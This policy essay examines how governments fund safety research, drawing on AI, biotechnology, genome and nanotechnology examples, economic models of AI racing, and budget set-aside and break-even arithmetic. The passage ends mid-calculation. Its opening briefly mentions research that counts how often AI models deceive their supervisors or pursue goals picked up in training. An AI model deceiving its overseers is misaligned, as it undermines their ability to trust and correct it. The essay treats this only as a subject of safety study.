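# How Governments Fund Safety Research: Grants, Dedicated Institutes and Lessons from Earlier Technologies

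## Why governments pay for safety research, and the forms the money takes

Safety research aims mainly to find, measure or reduce the harm a technology can do. In nuclear power, engineers cut off the cooling water to a small test reactor and record how hot the fuel gets before the emergency supply arrives. In genetic engineering, microbiologists check whether a laboratory strain of bacteria can survive in the human gut, since a strain that dies there is a safer carrier for foreign genes. In artificial intelligence, researchers give a model tasks in which it could deceive its supervisors and count how often it does. Much of the AI work concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend rather than others it picked up in training.

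Governments pay for a good deal of safety research. But companies that sell a product usually pay to make it safe, so public funding needs a justification.

### Why firms do too little

The oldest reason for governments to pay for safety research is that others can copy what a firm learns. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that private firms therefore invest less in ideas than society would want. *Position* (2025), a paper urging AI companies to release small versions of their models for outside study, applies his argument to AI safety. Safety research is also a fixed cost, which a firm pays up front and which stays the same however much the firm goes on to sell.

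Suppose a $10 million study would cut the expected accident cost of a product by $1 a unit, and the industry will sell 20 million units. A monopolist would gain $20 million, so it would commission the study. Five equal firms would gain $4 million each, so none would pay for it alone, although together they would come out $10 million ahead. If the findings will leak, each firm does best to wait for another to pay.

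Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that AI methods and algorithms spread between firms more easily than physical assets do, and notes that many experts doubt small improvements to existing techniques will be enough for much more capable systems. Trout works for an AI insurer and wants compulsory insurance to finance part of the research, but still calls public grants essential. Insurers have little reason to fund speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to the products they already cover.

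A firm that does safety research may also keep the results to itself. Company scientists generally want to publish, but their employers generally want to limit disclosure, according to *Bread Upon the Waters* (2025), a study of corporate science. A rival that never hears about a hazard may then build it into its own product.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, and that firms have less incentive to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Courts can make a firm pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what the firm owns. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot cover the damages it owes. A company worth $5 billion loses the same $5 billion whether its accident costs the world $10 billion or $500 billion.

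### When safety pays for itself

Companies have a commercial reason to make products safe for their buyers, because unsafe products lose customers. Trout accepts much of this argument. An AI company that stopped its models from stating false things as fact would win a lot of business, so AI companies surely spend heavily on the problem. Where rival products are close substitutes, competition for customers can even push firms to spend more on safety than is worthwhile. But this incentive depends on the victim being the buyer, and people who live downwind of a plant, for example, can't take their business elsewhere.

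*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses how far profit motivates firms to prevent everyday errors. In its setup, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The provider decides how much safety training to do and negotiates its fees. Each agency then adds its own safety training and competes for travellers. When the chatbot gives bad advice, the agency takes the blame. Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the whole industry's profit.

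The provider tends to invest too little because its training helps every agency, but it recovers only part of the gain through fees. In Tsoy's model, when the agencies also do some training and pay by subscription, the provider invests φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times the level that would be best for the industry. Here φ is the provider's bargaining power and ρ measures how well its training data carries over to the agencies' tasks, both between 0 and 1. If both are one half, the provider invests a quarter of what would be best for the industry. A subsidy could fill the gap, and Tsoy suggests that a regulator could recover some of the cost by taxing the firms that benefit. The main welfare measure leaves out harm to consumers from accidents, so the shortfall for society is presumably larger. The model also leaves out catastrophes.

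The profit motive looks much weaker for catastrophes. Preventing a rare disaster gives a firm no reliable edge over its rivals, and Trout argues that AI companies therefore neglect such risks. The evidence is suggestive at best. It consists of press accounts of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have more priority, and neither measures spending. Recent economic models are more useful for seeing where the incentive fails, but they rest on assumptions that nobody has been able to test.

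Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, start with a single firm deciding whether to release a product now or test it first. The firm's choice matches society's when

harm to others ÷ the firm's own liability = benefit to consumers ÷ the firm's profit.

If consumers gain $2 for every $1 of profit, the firm releases at the right time when an accident costs others $2 for every $1 the firm must pay. In a catastrophe, others could lose far more for every $1 the firm pays, and the firm would then release too early. If there are two firms and the first to launch gains an advantage, both may launch immediately, even though waiting one period would have given them a perfect test. Funding better tests does little good if firms won't wait for the results. In the same model, firms can also wait too long, each holding back to learn from its rival's launch.

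*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Past a critical number, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a disaster would hit them whether or not they took part. Giving each firm more resources can make a small market safer, but past the critical number it makes the market less safe (UChicago Harris, 2026). A general subsidy to AI companies is therefore a risky way to buy safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers a little support for the underlying psychology, tracing unsafe choices to falling behind in a two-player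 race game with human subjects.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) suggests that requiring more safety research while AI companies keep racing would reduce the danger much less than slowing them down. In its analysis, three companies that each count only a third of the danger their own speed adds get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the race continued but every company had to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety, up from 5, the chance would fall only to 54 per cent. A common limit on the computing power they devote to making models more capable would stretch the period to 69 months and lower the chance to 4 per cent.

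These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The weak effect of safety spending is also partly an assumption, since in Gan's equations five times the computing power makes safety learning only about 1.6 times as fast. If safety research is more productive than that, the result should be better. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) also models a regulator that diverts computing power from customers to safety research. The regulator does best to use it early, because knowledge gained early lowers the danger at every later stage. Doing so cuts the 75 per cent to 51.

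Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, leave more room for firms to restrain themselves. Two firms choose how fast to develop, and a safety threshold rises at a fixed fraction *g* of their top speed. Disaster threatens only while the leading firm is above the threshold. If the danger there is a constant rate λ, two evenly matched firms do better keeping pace with safety than racing for ever when

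λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β),

where α − β is the rate at which profits grow if both go flat out. The left side is the risk of losing everything and the right side is the growth they give up by slowing down. With profit growth of 10 per cent a year and safety moving at half speed, pacing pays once the risk reaches 5 per cent a year. With safety moving at 80 per cent of top speed, 2 per cent is enough.

Fudenberg and Koh take the rate of safety progress, *g*, as given, but a government that pays for safety research is presumably trying to raise it. In their model, a higher *g* makes the technology safer at any given speed and reduces what firms lose by holding back. It doesn't guarantee restraint, because each firm is still tempted to get ahead. At low risk, racing is the only stable outcome. At medium risk, firms may settle into either racing or restraint, and at high risk racing is no longer stable.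 Even when safety progress almost matches firms' top speed, they still race at some levels of risk. Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress.

The case for public money is strongest for the kind of research Arrow described, whose findings many firms could use but none will pay for. Research is at most a partial remedy for racing, and governments that worry about racing will need rules as well as grants.

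### Six ways to pay

A project grant funds work that outside researchers have proposed. Experts usually review the proposal first, and the funding typically lasts a few years. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, describes its standard project grant as support for "a discrete, specified, circumscribed project".

A targeted call is a grant competition limited to problems that the funder has named. According to NIH's *Types of Notices of Funding Opportunities (NOFOs)*, a request for applications states the research area, the estimated money available and the estimated number of awards. Applicants still design their own projects within the listed topics, according to NIAID, the NIH's institute for infectious disease. Targeted calls can fill a research gap quickly, but *NIH’s Path to a Simpler Funding Opportunity Landscape* (Lorsch, 2026) says that some drew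 few or no applications and that narrow topics can keep out unexpected ideas. NIH had more than 800 funding announcements open at the start of 2025 and fewer than 500 at the end.

A programme-manager agency gives much more power to individual staff members. Such agencies are modelled on DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, whose managers choose, steer and end projects. *Fund Organizations Not Projects* (2022), from the American think tank IFP, cites former DARPA director Arati Prabhakar, who credits much of the model's success to that freedom.

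A dedicated institute is a standing organisation with its own staff and a defined mission, in this case the safety of one technology. The UK's AI Security Institute is an example. The government does not have to run such an organisation directly. Contractors manage the ten national laboratories overseen by the US Department of Energy's Office of Science, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science*.

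Some of those laboratories also host shared test facilities, where outsiders can use equipment that few of them could afford. The DOE Office of Science requires such a facility to be open to all, whatever their nationality or employer, and to allocate time by the merit of the proposed work. Users who intend to publish pay no fee, while those who want to keep their results private pay the full cost, which gives firms a reason to publish findings they might otherwise withhold.

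In a prize competition, the sponsor announces a target and a sum, entrants cover their own costs, and the sponsor pays only if someone reaches the target.

| Form | Who picks the problem | Who does the work | How long the money lasts | What the money buys | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project grant | The researcher, within the funder's remit | Outside teams, often at universities | A few years | One proposed piece of work | The funder, usually by not renewing |
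| Targeted call | The funder; applicants choose the approach | Outside teams | A few years; the call may not recur | Work on a named problem | The funder, usually by not renewing or repeating the call |
| Programme-manager agency | The programme manager | Contractors in firms, universities and laboratories | A few years, often in stages | Progress towards a technical goal | The programme manager, partway through |
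| Dedicated institute | Its leaders, within the mission | Its own staff | Open-ended, subject to government budgets | A lasting team and its equipment | The government or legislature |
| Shared test facility | Its users; reviewers decide who gets time | Visiting users, with resident staff | Many years for the facility, a short slot for each user | Equipment and the people who run it | The government body that pays for it |
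| Prize | The sponsor; entrants choose the method | Anyone who enters | Until someone wins or the deadline passes | A finished result | The sponsor, under the published rules; entrants can quit at any time |

In practice, governments combine these forms. An institute can run a grant competition, and a grant can pay for a team to use a shared facility.

Funders have to decide which form of funding suits each problem. Studying how reactor fuel behaves without coolant takes an expensive rig and people who will still be there in ten years to run it, whereas exploring a new idea about why AI systems pick up unintended goals may take two researchers and a modest grant. Funders also have to decide how to split the money among many problems without knowing beforehand which ones research can solve.

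## Deciding how much to spend

Governments set the size of a safety research budget in two main ways. They can reserve a fixed share of a larger budget, usually the one that pays for developing the technology, or they can estimate how much harm the research could prevent and compare that with its cost. The second method is harder because it requires forecasting accidents that mostly haven't happened yet. Often officials use neither and negotiate a sum, as they do for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

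Appeals for more AI safety funding tend to imply that it should be some share of AI spending, even when they don't name a figure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts, and calls for public and private research funding to speed up enough to keep pace. Holding a government to that goal would require a target ratio of safety to capabilities spending.

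### Reserving a share

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) works under such a ratio. Section 5921 of title 7 of the US Code requires the Secretary of Agriculture to reserve at least 2 per cent of the department's spending on biotechnology research for grants to study the environmental risks of genetically engineered organisms. A fixed share of this kind is called a set-aside. Congress passed the original law in 1990 and rewrote it in 2002, adding a list of research priorities, according to the amendment history in Justia's *Biotechnology risk assessment research* (2016).

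Congress's priorities, which FindLaw reproduces, include ways to limit the risks of engineered animals, plants and microbes, methods for tracking how they spread, and studies of how their genes pass into wild relatives. Congress also asked for comparisons with other ways of farming, which makes sense because the risk of an engineered crop matters relative to whatever farmers would otherwise plant.

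The law requires three USDA agencies to each withhold at least 2 per cent of their own biotechnology research spending, according to an archived USDA page. Two of the agencies award the money through a targeted yearly call for proposals, which they write together. They also pick the reviewers and make the final awards.

The latest call from NIFA, the US Department of Agriculture's grant-making institute, is the *Biotechnology Risk Assessment Research Grants Program* (2026), which offers about $5 million. NIFA expects to make seven awards, with up to $650,000 for a research project lasting two to four years. Applicants can propose to study how to contain a gene drive, a genetic change built to spread itself through a wild population. They can also study how long an engineered crop's seeds lie dormant in the soil after a field trial, or whether engineered genes give an advantage to the weeds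 that pick them up.

NIFA ties all of this to the decisions of federal regulators, who must work out whether an engineered organism poses a hazard, how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether an unmodified organism would cause the same harm. Applicants should produce findings that a regulator could use in a risk assessment, but they needn't carry one out themselves.

The programme is still very small. If the agencies withhold only the minimum, $5 million implies that they count about $250 million a year as biotechnology research. Seven grants can cover only a small part of the research needed on crops, trees, fish, insects, livestock and bacteria.

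The Human Genome Project was an international effort to read the full sequence of human DNA. NIH, one of its two main American funders, at first reserved 3 per cent of its genome budget for ethical, legal and social questions. It later raised the share to 5 per cent, and in 1993 Congress made that a legal minimum. The money paid for research on genetic privacy, on how patients cope with test results, and on discrimination by insurers and employers.

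It is hard to say how much this research changed. Congress banned genetic discrimination in health insurance and employment in 2008, but legislators had been proposing such bills since the mid-1990s, and many groups had lobbied for them. Critics complained early on that the programme had no way to turn its findings into policy. Others doubted that scholars would criticise a project that paid them. The agriculture programme is much smaller but has the advantage of a clear audience for its findings.

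These percentages reflect what a legislature or an agency would accept, and none appears to rest on an estimate of the harm at stake. A set-aside can still be useful because it protects safety research from annual competition for funding, much as a fixed share of the NIH budget long protected AIDS research. It also grows automatically when the government spends more on the technology.

### How a share can go wrong

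The agriculture law applies to biotechnology research "as defined and determined by the Secretary", so the department that has to set aside the money also decides how much money the rule covers. If officials reclassified a $50 million programme of gene-assisted plant breeding as ordinary breeding, the minimum set-aside would fall by $1 million, equal to a fifth of the 2026 grants, and few people outside the department would notice.

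Funders can also inflate the safety side of the ratio by relabelling work they already support as safety research. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* shows how much room they have. It estimated how much of the AI money from the computing directorate of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) went to trustworthy AI from 2018 to 2022. Analysts searched the directorate's awards for AI terms, which gave about 1,000 grants a year, and drew 100 at random from each year. They discarded the grants that weren't about AI and sorted the rest by title and abstract. Their definition of trustworthy AI included robustness, fairness, privacy and interpretability, the study of why a model gives the answers it does.

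Grants with one of those as their main aim received about 10 to 15 per cent of the AI money, or roughly 18 per cent if grants with a partial focus are included. But NSF's dedicated programmes for trustworthy AI spent only around $20 million a year, or 2.5 per cent of the nearly $800 million it spent on all AI research. If Congress had required a 10 per cent share in 2022, NSF could have honestly reported either that it was already well past the target or that it had reached only a quarter of it, depending on which grants it counted.

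The estimates are also rough. Interpretability received about 2 per cent, or roughly two grants in a sample of 100. Privacy work grew from under 1 per cent to over 6, yet the total for trustworthy AI showed no trend, so either other topics lost ground or the samples were too small to show one. An auditor checking a legal set-aside would need full applications and published rules for sorting them, and sorting would still take a lot of judgment.

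Even if a government gives safety a fair share of its AI research budget, the sum will be small if the budget is small. The US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The table shows what three different shares of each figure would come to, including the one-third that some AI researchers want for safety.

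| Share | Precedent or proposal | Applied to $3.3 billion of federal AI research | Applied to $109 billion of private AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | USDA biotechnology research | $66 million | $2.2 billion |
| 5% | NIH genome research | $165 million | $5.5 billion |
| One third | Proposal for AI research budgets | $1.1 billion | $36 billion |

The last column is only a rough guide, because investment pays for much more than research. But it does show the problem with basing the set-aside on a government's own research budget when companies do most of the development. The set-aside doesn't grow as the companies spend more, even though the danger does.

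A safety budget set as a share of AI research funding also depends on political decisions that have little to do with safety. In 2021 a national commission urged the US government to raise non-defence AI research funding to $32 billion by 2026. One third of that would have been about $10.7 billion. Congress and the agencies never came close to the target, so one third of actual funding in 2025 would have been about a tenth as much.

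### Working out the break-even point

The alternative to setting spending as a share is to base it on what the research is worth. Nobody can forecast that with any confidence, but an analyst can use a break-even analysis to work out how much harm a programme must prevent to cover its cost, and then judge whether preventing that much is plausible.

RAND, an American policy research organisation, applied this reasoning in an October 2025 report on what must be true for measures against AI risk to justify their cost. A study that the discussion site Society Speaks posted for public debate in March 2026 applied break-even analysis to a major national investment in trustworthy AI research. The study covers a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, which is sensible because no single set of assumptions deserves much trust.

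An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that AI accidents and misuse will cause expected losses of $50 billion a year for the next ten years. "Expected" means that each possible loss counts in proportion to its probability, so a 5 per cent yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster would be enough to produce that figure. Ignoring discounting, a $10 billion programme breaks even when it prevents this fraction of the losses:

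$10 billion ÷ ($50 billion × 10 years) = 2 per cent.

The programme has to prevent 20 per cent of the losses if they are $5 billion a year, which is a lot to ask, but only 0.2 per cent if they are $500 billion.

Other changes have smaller effects individually, but together they matter. Discounting future losses at 3 per cent a year raises the threshold from 2 per cent to 2.3 per cent. If instead the research produces nothing useful for three years, only seven years of losses remain to be reduced and the threshold is 2.9 per cent. If the research also has only a one-in-four chance of working, it must prevent about 11 per cent of those losses when it does work. The analyst should also leave out accidents that companies would have prevented with their own money, which raises the threshold further.

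The guess of $50 billion a year in losses can be compared with the cost of a 2024 computer failure that AI didn't cause. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, costing US firms more than $5 billion and the world about $13 billion, according to estimates collected by Jackson (2026) in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. Losses of $50 billion a year would equal nearly four such outages worldwide every year. Jackson expects AI accidents to become a regular feature of the economy, each costing from millions to billions of dollars. Ordinary accidents could add up to $50 billion a year if they were frequent enough. Otherwise most of the total would have to come from rare disasters, whose losses are the hardest to estimate.

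A programme can pass a break-even test and still be the wrong size. Suppose the first $1 billion would prevent 1.9 per cent of the $500 billion in losses, and the remaining $9 billion another 0.5 per cent. The whole programme would prevent $12 billion in losses for $10 billion, so it would pass. But the last $9 billion would prevent only $2.5 billion in losses, so a funder looking only at the total would waste most of the money. To choose the right amount, the funder has to estimate the marginal return, which is the extra benefit from the next unit of money.

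### Putting a price on extinction

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) tries to estimate how much to spend on preventing the most extreme harm, the death of everyone. He starts from the value that US policymakers place on a life, around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per head. If that risk is spread over the next two decades, Jones calculates, spending 5 per cent of GDP every year to avoid it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works.

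This rough figure is the value of removing the whole risk. Spending that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth a tenth as much, or about half a per cent of GDP a year. Jones therefore builds a model in which society gives up some consumption now for a better chance of surviving. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

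The model's estimate of the best level of spending varies widely with its inputs. In the version Klement describes in *preventing the terminator scenario*, an investor's newsletter, the estimate in the starting case is about four times what the US government spends on defence. If the risk over the next ten years is half as large, the estimate is 8.3 per cent of GDP. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half, it is 5.9 per cent. Placing value on future generations raises the figure to 29.5 per cent.

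Jones estimates that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States in effect spent about 4 per cent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. He argues that if AI is at least as dangerous, as many experts believe, a comparable investment could be worthwhile.

Covid shows that a rich country can bear a cost of 4 per cent of annual output in an emergency, but it is weak evidence about the right size of a research budget. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 0.3 per cent risk of death is worth $30,000 per person, or more than 30 per cent of annual output per head, yet the country gave up only 4 per cent. Perhaps the lost activity averted only part of the risk, or perhaps societies don't act as if every life were worth $10 million when a whole population is in danger. Some of the lost activity was also just people staying at home to avoid getting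 ill.

If a life is valued at $10 million, a $10 billion programme breaks even by saving 1,000 expected lives. Among about 340 million Americans, that means lowering each person's risk of death by about three in a million. If AI carried a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone, the programme would need to remove only about one part in 3,400 of that risk.

This is a good reason to think that current budgets are too small, but it can't help a funder choose which programme to back. No evaluation could detect an effect of three in a million, and almost any project that someone can link to extinction would pass the same test. The case for spending depends on whether research reduces the risk at all, and the value of a life has no bearing on that. Jones told Gilson (2026) in an interview that he doesn't claim to know the right figure.

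His model also covers any spending that lowers the risk, including research. One per cent of US GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, about 90 times what the federal government spends on all non-defence AI research. There are surely too few trained safety researchers to use that much money well soon. His result supports rapid growth in the research budget, and perhaps large spending on other defences, but not an immediate jump to $300 billion in grants.

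### Dividing a laboratory's computing power

AI companies divide computing power as well as money. In Gan's second model, a regulator can tell an AI company to move computing power into safety research. At the start, the company puts 50 per cent of its computing power into making its models more capable, 5 per cent into safety and 45 per cent into serving customers. It takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts.

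The regulator can ask for only limited sacrifices. In the main case, customers can lose at most 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. No new capability can be delayed by more than 12 months, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake the company.

The cut from 75 per cent to 51 mentioned above depends on a high starting risk. If the chance of catastrophe starts at only 25 per cent, the same policy lowers it to 14. The second drop looks much smaller, but the policy does about the same work in both cases. Gan adds up the danger over the whole period into a cumulative hazard *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is

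*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*).

*H* falls from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second, so the policy removes about half of the hazard both times. A funder who disputes Gan's starting risk could therefore still accept the estimate of what safety research achieves, although that estimate also rests on untested assumptions.

Gan also asks whether customers or capability research should give up the computing power. Taking it from customers keeps development on schedule. Taking it from capability research slows development, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models and for the computing power that becomes free when development ends. Customers are the better source if they will get at least 63.5 per cent of the computing power when development ends. Below that, some should come from capability research as well. The answer also depends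 on how the company initially divides its computing power. At least 73 per cent of one leading AI company's spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its 2026 accounts, which is enough in Gan's analysis to make capability research the better source.

In most versions of the model, a set-aside that commits to a constant share before anyone knows how safety research works does little harm. The exception is when safety work also makes AI systems more capable. A constant share then speeds up development as a side effect, so the regulator needs to know what kind of safety research the company is doing.

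### Is a third the right share?

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan reports. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to date to aligning superintelligent AI, over four years.

Because the pledge covered only computing power secured "to date", it set a fixed amount. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, 20 per cent of what it had secured in 2023 is only about 1 per cent of what it has two years later. The amount set aside under the Bengio proposal would instead grow with the research budget.

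Gan's equations make it possible to work out roughly what a third would cost an AI company, treating computing power as its research budget. Capability and safety research together use 55 per cent of the total, so safety's third would be about 18 per cent, up from 5. If all of that came from capability research, its share would fall from 50 per cent to about 37. The pace of research in the model varies with the square root of the computing power it uses, so it would slow to

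√(37 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.86

of its former speed. Because the company's computing power keeps growing, it would reach the endpoint after a little under 20 months instead of 18.

Customers would lose more if the computing power came from them. Safety would need 25 per cent of the total to match half of an unchanged capability budget, which would leave customers with 25 per cent instead of 45. Gan also values customer services by the square root of their computing power, so customers would lose about a quarter of that value, or more than four and a half months' worth of services. That is over twice the loss in Gan's main case. Devoting a third of its research budget to safety is therefore a large but bearable commitment for a company, especially if the computing power comes out of capability research.

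A government could also afford to spend a third. One third of US federal spending on non-defence AI research is $1.1 billion a year, or $11 billion over a decade, slightly more than the programme in the invented example. If losses were again $50 billion a year, the spending would have to prevent 2.2 per cent of them to cover its cost. If companies also put a third of the $109 billion in private investment into safety research, the total would be about $37 billion a year, or one-eighth of the 1 per cent of GDP that Jones finds worthwhile in most scenarios.

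So a third looks modest beside the estimates of what is at stake, if those estimates are roughly right. The stronger objection is that the proposal covers "ethical use" as well as safety, and the NSF example shows how much a broad category can include. A government that adopted the rule would do better to treat the share as a minimum and have an outside body decide what counts toward it. It could then use estimates of marginal return to decide whether to spend more.

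Public research budgets would still be too small a base for setting safety spending, because they don't fund most AI development. Jones ends his paper by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, should fund safety research. Revenue would grow with companies' spending on chips rather than government spending on research. A 1 per cent tax on $100 billion of annual chip sales would raise $1 billion a year, nearly a third of the federal AI research budget.

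## Drawing up the list of research problems

A funder with a budget still has to decide which research to support. A concern such as "nanoparticles might poison people" is too vague to base a grant proposal on. Someone first has to trace how the harm would occur, find the steps that nobody understands, and turn each gap into a question that a research team could answer.

Some manufacturers, for example, put silver nanoparticles, specks too small to see with an ordinary microscope, into sports socks because silver kills the bacteria that cause odour. To harm river fish, the silver would have to wash out of the socks, get through the sewage works, reach the fish in a form they absorb and build up to a harmful dose. A funder could pay for a study of each step. But all the studies depend on finding silver particles in dirty water, so a method for detecting them should come first on the list.

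Lists like this soon outgrow any budget, so funders have to rank them.

### The nanotechnology lists

The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) coordinates the US agencies with a stake in materials engineered at the scale of billionths of a metre. In 2006 the agencies spent $37.7 million on environmental, health and safety research, 3 per cent of their $1.3 billion for nanotechnology, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012) lists $90 million reported by the agencies for 2010, or about 5 per cent.

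Some of that money may not have gone to safety. For 18 per cent of the 2010 projects that the auditors reviewed, it wasn't clear that safety was the main aim. If those projects were of average size, they account for about $16 million of the $90 million. The auditors had already advised the White House science office, in GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008), to give agencies better guidance on what to count, but the office never issued any.

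The first list from the US National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), in 2006, had 75 research needs. A year later the NNI cut them to 25, which became the core of its 2008 strategy, with five each in measurement, human health, the environment, exposure and risk management. A National Academies committee reviewed the strategy in 2009, and its *Evaluation of the Federal Strategy* concluded that the document wasn't really a research strategy.

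They couldn't work out how the NNI had chosen the 25 needs or which mattered most. Some of the timing made little sense. For instance, the NNI had identified new ways of measuring the particles' surface area as critical, but scheduled the work for ten years later. The strategy also had no goals, measures of progress or estimate of the money or staff required. One of the needs was to "characterize exposures among workers", and it's hard to see how anyone could tell when that was finished.

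To decide which research needs agencies were already meeting, the NNI had looked at 246 projects from 2006. Most were basic nanoscience or work on applications, with no stated connection to risk. A need could therefore appear to be met even if no project was studying the risk.

Much of the trouble came from the NNI's structure. Its safety working group had no authority over the 18 agencies involved, and the NNI had no budget of its own, so the group could do little more than compile the agencies' existing plans. The reviewers thought that agencies tended to plan research around their existing capabilities instead of the country's needs, and that nobody would be accountable for failure. The NNI was also responsible for promoting nanotechnology, and its strategy warned against filling safety gaps at the expense of basic research. The reviewers pointed to nuclear power, where Congress had separated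 regulation from development in 1974. They credited the NNI with getting the agencies to work together, which had avoided some duplication.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then asked the Council for a strategy of its own. The resulting report, published in January 2012, listed four broad priorities. The first three were to find out where nanomaterials are released, which processes affect both exposure and hazard, and how the particles behave in complex systems, from cells to ecosystems. The fourth was shared infrastructure, such as standard samples and linked databases.

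The committee also wanted agencies to hold their core spending at about $120 million a year for five years, according to the National Research Council's *Research Progress on Environmental, Health, and Safety Aspects of Engineered Nanomaterials* (2013). Public, private and international sources would add $22–24 million a year, including $10 million for characterising materials, $5 million for data systems and $3–5 million for standard samples. But the government soon revised its 2012 spending figure down to $102.7 million, so about three-quarters of the extra money would only have made up the shortfall.

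Spending on samples was sensible. The National Research Council noted that up to 40 per cent of the samples researchers sent to one federal laboratory contained endotoxin, a bacterial poison. Anyone who tested such a sample on animals could have blamed the particles for harm caused by the poison.

In 2013 the committee rated progress as green, yellow or red. Only one of 20 research indicators was green, the one for detecting nanomaterials in simple liquids such as purified water. Laboratories still had no routine way to monitor them in treated sewage, so work on the sock question could not have got past its first step. Of six indicators for how agencies organised the work, none was green and three were red. No organisation had enough budgetary authority to carry out a strategy, safety work was still not separate from promotion, and partnerships with industry had barely begun. A year is too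 short to judge research results, so the ratings for organisation are more informative.

Two university centres did some of the work that the agencies' plans had left open. NSF and the EPA set them up in 2008, led by Duke University and the University of California, Los Angeles, with about $38 million over five years. Their researchers adapted existing instruments to detect nanomaterials and developed rapid tests to screen many materials for toxicity. These tests measure short-term effects, and nobody had shown that they could predict the effects of years of low exposure. But the centres were the only direct support the committee found for standard tests of harm to ecosystems.

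The NNI published a new safety strategy in October 2011, its coordinating office gained a safety coordinator, and agencies continued to report safety spending separately. The NNI said its strategy was closely in line with the Council's, according to Nanowerk's *NRC report maps well with National Nanotechnology Initiative's EHS research strategy* (2012). By then the NNI and the Council mostly agreed about what to study, but nobody could direct money across agencies to the highest priorities. The committee wanted one agency with a safety mission to take the lead. GAO asked for dated targets and cost estimates, but in June 2016 an NNI official confirmed that there were no new targets and no estimate of the resources needed.

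Findings also weren't reaching the people who write the rules. In 2013 the National Research Council was still worried about whether research would inform decisions on risk. Federal safety research in 2010 most often covered carbon nanotubes, nanosilver and titanium dioxide, although patents suggested that future products would use a wider range of materials. Another study of titanium dioxide would probably have been little help to a regulator who had to rule on a new coating.

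### How AI researchers rank their problems

In AI, the most explicit rankings come from surveys and workshops. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided AI reliability and security research into 105 areas for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew, and 53 did so. For each area, respondents marked from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with two statements. The statement on importance was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. The statement on tractability was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Then

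promise = average importance × average tractability,

with a maximum of 25. Tools for monitoring AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves, scored 4.67 × 4.22 = 19.70 and came fourth.

Nine people rated that area, but many others had only three or four raters. Forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models grow ranked first, with a score of 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25. The 5.00 was the average of three ratings. If one of them had been a 3, the area would have scored 18.4 and come sixth. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas, more than a quarter of the list, because too few people had rated them. They also meant the top 15 to include only areas that averaged at least 4 on both measures, but two in the published table fall short on tractability.

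The $10 million test puts expensive problems at a disadvantage. Access control (limiting who can reach an AI system and what they can do with it) scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues list such problems separately, and a government that can spend $100 million over ten years should probably start with them.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, used a smaller panel and a more elaborate formula. They interviewed five experts, drew up about 60 possible projects and held a workshop where 14 people added more and rated the importance of each. Seven other experts estimated the effort, and the researchers counted existing efforts on each of the final 68 projects. They then calculated

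cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

Before averaging, they converted importance ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions the experts had read. The conversion gives enormous weight to the top mark. Suppose ten experts rate a project, six giving it a 4 and four a 5. Its importance is

(6 × 10 + 4 × 100) ÷ 10 = 46,

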